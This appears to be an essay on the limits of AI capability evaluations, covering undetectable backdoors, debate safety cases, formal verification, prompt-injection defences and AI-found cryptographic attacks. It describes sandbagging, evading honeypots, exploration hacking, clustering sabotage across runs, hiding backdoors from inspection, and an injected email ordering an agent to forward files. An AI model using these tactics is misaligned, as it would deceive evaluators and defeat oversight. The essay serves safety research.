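In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations give only lower bounds on capability. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with the right prompt, tools or training.

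Their clearest example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the CyberSecEval 2 security tests, it exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, software that supplies tools and organizes the work. The success rate rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Today's models are far more capable, but the example still shows how much of a model's ability a test can miss.

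Such jumps are easy to explain when a task has many steps. A model that completes each of five steps half of the time completes the whole task about 3% of the time. If a new tool raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task about 59% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so partial competence at the separate steps is hard to interpret.

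Further training can also reveal or add abilities. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can apply training methods invented after the evaluators tested it.

A model may also deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. One remedy is to train the model on correct solutions until it performs as well as it can. This might work for finding known kinds of software flaws, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it can't work for superhuman abilities, because nobody has correct solutions to train on.

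Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. If evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous help from a model, their failure is good evidence that attackers will fail too. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals or publishes the weights. They may also never match a government's experts. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or abilities.

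The exception doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to bring out. Testers can set up honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm unnoticed. A model that misbehaves in one gives a lower bound on misbehaviour, but a model that doesn't may be well behaved or may have recognized the test.

Researchers can still bound an average effect from both sides. They could give the model to some randomly chosen novices and only ordinary internet access to others, then put a confidence interval around the difference in success. The interval would bound the effect for novices of that kind, with those tools and that much time, working on a substitute task, but it would not bound what the most skilled attacker could do.

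### The comparison with aircraft

Some researchers reply that this asks too much. We consider aircraft safe without a proof that covers every conceivable case. Engineers know the temperatures, pressures and speeds at which an aircraft will fly, design it for those conditions and keep it within them. By the same reasoning, developers could control where an AI system operates and collect strong evidence about its behaviour there.

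Aircraft do have upper bounds of a kind. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, catastrophic failures should be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the rates, so they don't need to fly a billion test hours. If an accident requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is once in 10 billion hours.

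A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Its inputs vary in far more ways than the weather does, and attackers look for the inputs that cause trouble. The reply is strongest where developers can restrict the system's surroundings, for example by denying it internet access.

Another reply is that lower bounds may be enough for policy. If a model has helped design a weapon in a test, governments can act without knowing what else it could do. That works if evaluators find dangers quickly. But when a release depends on passing evaluations, developers and regulators will be tempted to treat a pass as proof of safety.

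### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a very long search can miss a serious danger. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a program that decides on loans, and the company wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved.

The company can use digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

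1. It trains an accurate classifier in the ordinary way.
2. It adds a routine that reads the least significant digits of an application and checks whether they form a valid signature of the rest.
3. If they do, the program gives the answer that the company wants. Otherwise, it gives the classifier's answer.

Let the harm H be the share of applications for which a tiny change reverses the decision. With the backdoor, H is 100%, but the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered program differs from the original. If the original classifier is robust, every feasible attack by the bank fails, and the lower bound on H stays at zero.

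A bank that can read the program would notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, which hides the backdoor even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. It uses a simple type of classifier that computes many random features of an input x,

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

and learns only how to weight them. The sign of the weighted sum determines the answer. An honest company draws the numbers in g from a bell curve. A dishonest one first picks a secret vector v, then draws each g so that g · v is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum changes sign too, and so does the answer.

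To anyone who doesn't know v, the numbers look like ordinary random draws. An efficient test for the difference could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve.

Undetectable backdoors also rule out some upper bounds. An efficient and sound verifier that could certify honestly trained classifiers as robust could never certify backdoored ones, because they aren't robust, so it would tell the two kinds apart. If no efficient test can do that, no such verifier exists. Conversely, a certificate rules out backdoors within the range it covers. For the 35.84% of images that the verifier certified on the AD-CERT network, no backdoor can work with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

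However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the second construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the company can with it. An ordinary attack would therefore show that the classifier isn't robust, though it wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

Their own construction avoids this problem for a different kind of failure, in which two very different inputs get almost the same output. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer picks a secret list of whole numbers z and draws the matrix so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the output.

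Even with unlimited computing power, a tester can distinguish these matrices from honest ones with an advantage of only about √(m/n). The trainer's advantage over everyone else in finding such pairs grows roughly as 2^(n/m). For n/m = 100, ignoring smaller factors, the tester's advantage is 10% and the trainer's is about 10^30. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them.

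*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to image classifiers that someone else has trained. Nobody can describe the distribution of ordinary trained weights, so the paper uses copies of a clean model with added Gaussian noise for comparison. Researchers have also extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far too inefficient for practical use.

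All these attackers control the training or the weights. Someone who can only slip examples into the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on labelled examples can teach the model a secret trigger rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part.

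Because inspecting a finished model may not reveal a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues consider other defenses. The bank could supply the random numbers for training and require the company to prove that it ran the agreed training program. It could also add noise to every application before classifying it, as in randomized smoothing, if it knows how large the backdoor's changes can be. Training the model a little further is less reliable, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

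### The debate safety case

For alignment, too, an upper bound might come from the training procedure. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so the specification need not mention intent. They aim to prove that at most a share w (ε in their notation) of the agent's outputs are wrong.

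The agent learns through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The judge is a human or a model that imitates one. A complex argument may have ten parts, each with ten parts of its own, so after three levels there are 1,000 small claims, too many for a judge to check. The debaters pursue one disputed part at each level, and the judge decides only the last small claim. If both debaters play well, a false answer should lose because the opponent can lead the debate to the flaw.

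The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. A model could prevent this by never trying certain good strategies, so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and write that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.
- Debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. A newer form of debate may prevent this, but only for questions where small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the outcome.
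- The judges make no large systematic errors, and neither do the models that imitate them.
- Developers continue the debate training while the agent is in use, so that its error rate doesn't drift above w.
- A few errors can't cause serious harm. The agent works in a data centre without an outside connection, and developers reset the centre after each run of perhaps 12 hours.

If all this held, it would give an upper bound on the error rate. Testers could get a matching lower bound, at least for questions with known answers, by counting the agent's mistakes on them. But Buhl and colleagues state that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

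The last assumption also requires more than a low average rate of bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, w is 1%, and successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions. We would expect at most 10 bad actions per run. If bad actions occur independently, the probability of 30 or more is about 2 in 10 million.

A scheming agent could instead take 30 bad actions in a third of its runs and none in the others. The average is still 1%, but a third of the runs now contain enough bad actions for sabotage. Isolating the runs doesn't prevent this, because the agent could choose at random in each run whether to misbehave. Without independence, getting the probability of sabotage below one in a million would require a w below 3 in 100 million. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the risk from a probability distribution for the error rate, and that distribution would have to allow for such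 clustering.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

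Proving safety in a world model would supply the missing conditions directly, but the model's error limits the resulting bound. Suppose a verifier proves that an unacceptable outcome has a probability of at most u in the model, and the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most d. The real probability is then at most u + d. If u is one in a million and d is 1%, the upper bound is about 1%, and proving a smaller u would hardly lower it.

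Critics doubt that anyone can make d small for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof applies to a mathematical model, not the physical world, and that we have no accurate enough models of things as complicated as human biology. The specification is a problem too, since it would have to define harm to people in mathematical terms. These objections are weaker for a system with a narrow task, such as controlling a machine with well-understood physics.

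Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with a £59 million programme. By late 2026, the clearest progress was in writing proofs, which AI had made much easier for software. This removes only one of the three obstacles, because the approach also needs a world model and a specification.

### Proofs about the software around a model

The new proofs have been most useful for software, because a program's behaviour has an exact mathematical description. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, the earlier verification of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

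Each proof establishes a precise and limited claim. The proofs for one RISC-V chip library show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover longer inputs or programs with several threads, and they place no limit on what a language model might say.

Other designs limit what a model's mistakes can do. An AI agent that reads email may come across a message with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward private files, and follow them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the user's request from such untrusted text:

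1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model extracts information from emails and documents, but can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a security policy, for example that a confidential file may go only to people who already have access to it.

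Text in an email can't add a step to the program, because the first model never sees it, but it can still change the data the program uses. If the user asks the agent to send a file to the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who edits the notes can substitute another address. The policy then has to block the action. In AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent without them.

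The guarantee covers which actions untrusted text can trigger, and it holds only if the interpreter works correctly and the policy forbids the right things. An email can still make the second model write a false summary. A malicious user can ask for harmful help, and the first model could write a harmful program that the policy allows.

Such proofs therefore bound harm through particular channels. In the debate safety case, they could support the assumption that the agent can't escape from its data centre or send out malicious code, but they couldn't show that the agent is honest in its research papers.

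### Relying on the best known attack

Cryptographers have long worked without a proven upper bound on the harm an attacker can do. An attack on an encryption system gives a lower bound on that harm by showing that breaking the system takes at most a certain amount of computation. Nobody has proved that breaking the standard systems requires an infeasible amount.

The proofs that exist are conditional. They show that breaking a lattice-based system would also solve another lattice problem that experts assume is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticizes one well-known proof for assuming that problems about ideal lattices, which have a lot of algebraic structure, are hard. The post argues that attacks have weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend relying on them.

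In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on structured lattices, found by AI, that would run on a quantum computer. Two US cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such lattices. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

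The attack matters because of how its cost grows. For a fixed number of lattice components, the number of steps is roughly

2^(c(log₂ n)²),

where n is the size of each component and c depends on the attack and the number of components. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would square the cost of an attack whose exponent grows in proportion to n. In the new attack, the exponent rises only from 64c to 81c. The standards use n = 256, so a cost above 2^1000 means that c is above 15, if we ignore smaller factors. With c = 1, the attack would take only 2^64 steps. The panel expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the attack cheaper against real systems.

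The attack therefore changed what cryptographers know about structured lattices, but the standards remain in place. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues them, is still confident in their security, and Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. The undetectable backdoor with the secret vector v relies on lattices without this extra structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use such lattices, and the panel regards its results as evidence for those systems' security.

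HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, did worse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July attack that, according to CyberScoop, halved HAWK's effective key strength. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such stress-testing strengthens the field.

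Surviving attacks does not prove that a system is secure. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The assumptions behind conditional proofs can also turn out to be false. The Cryptography Incident Review Group says that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard it is to solve logical formulas, and that this has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices.

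AI evaluators have less reason than cryptographers to assume that the best known attack is close to the best possible one. Cryptographers can study the same system for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Anyone can check a claimed cryptographic break by decrypting a message or forging a signature, but experts may disagree about whether a model's advice would help build a weapon.

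The panel asks AI companies to report which systems they tried to break, what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Capability evaluators could easily adopt this practice from cryptography by publishing the same details for every failed attempt, including the tools, any further training and the number of tries. Readers of the original GPT-4 Turbo result could then have seen that the 5% came from a test with little scaffolding.
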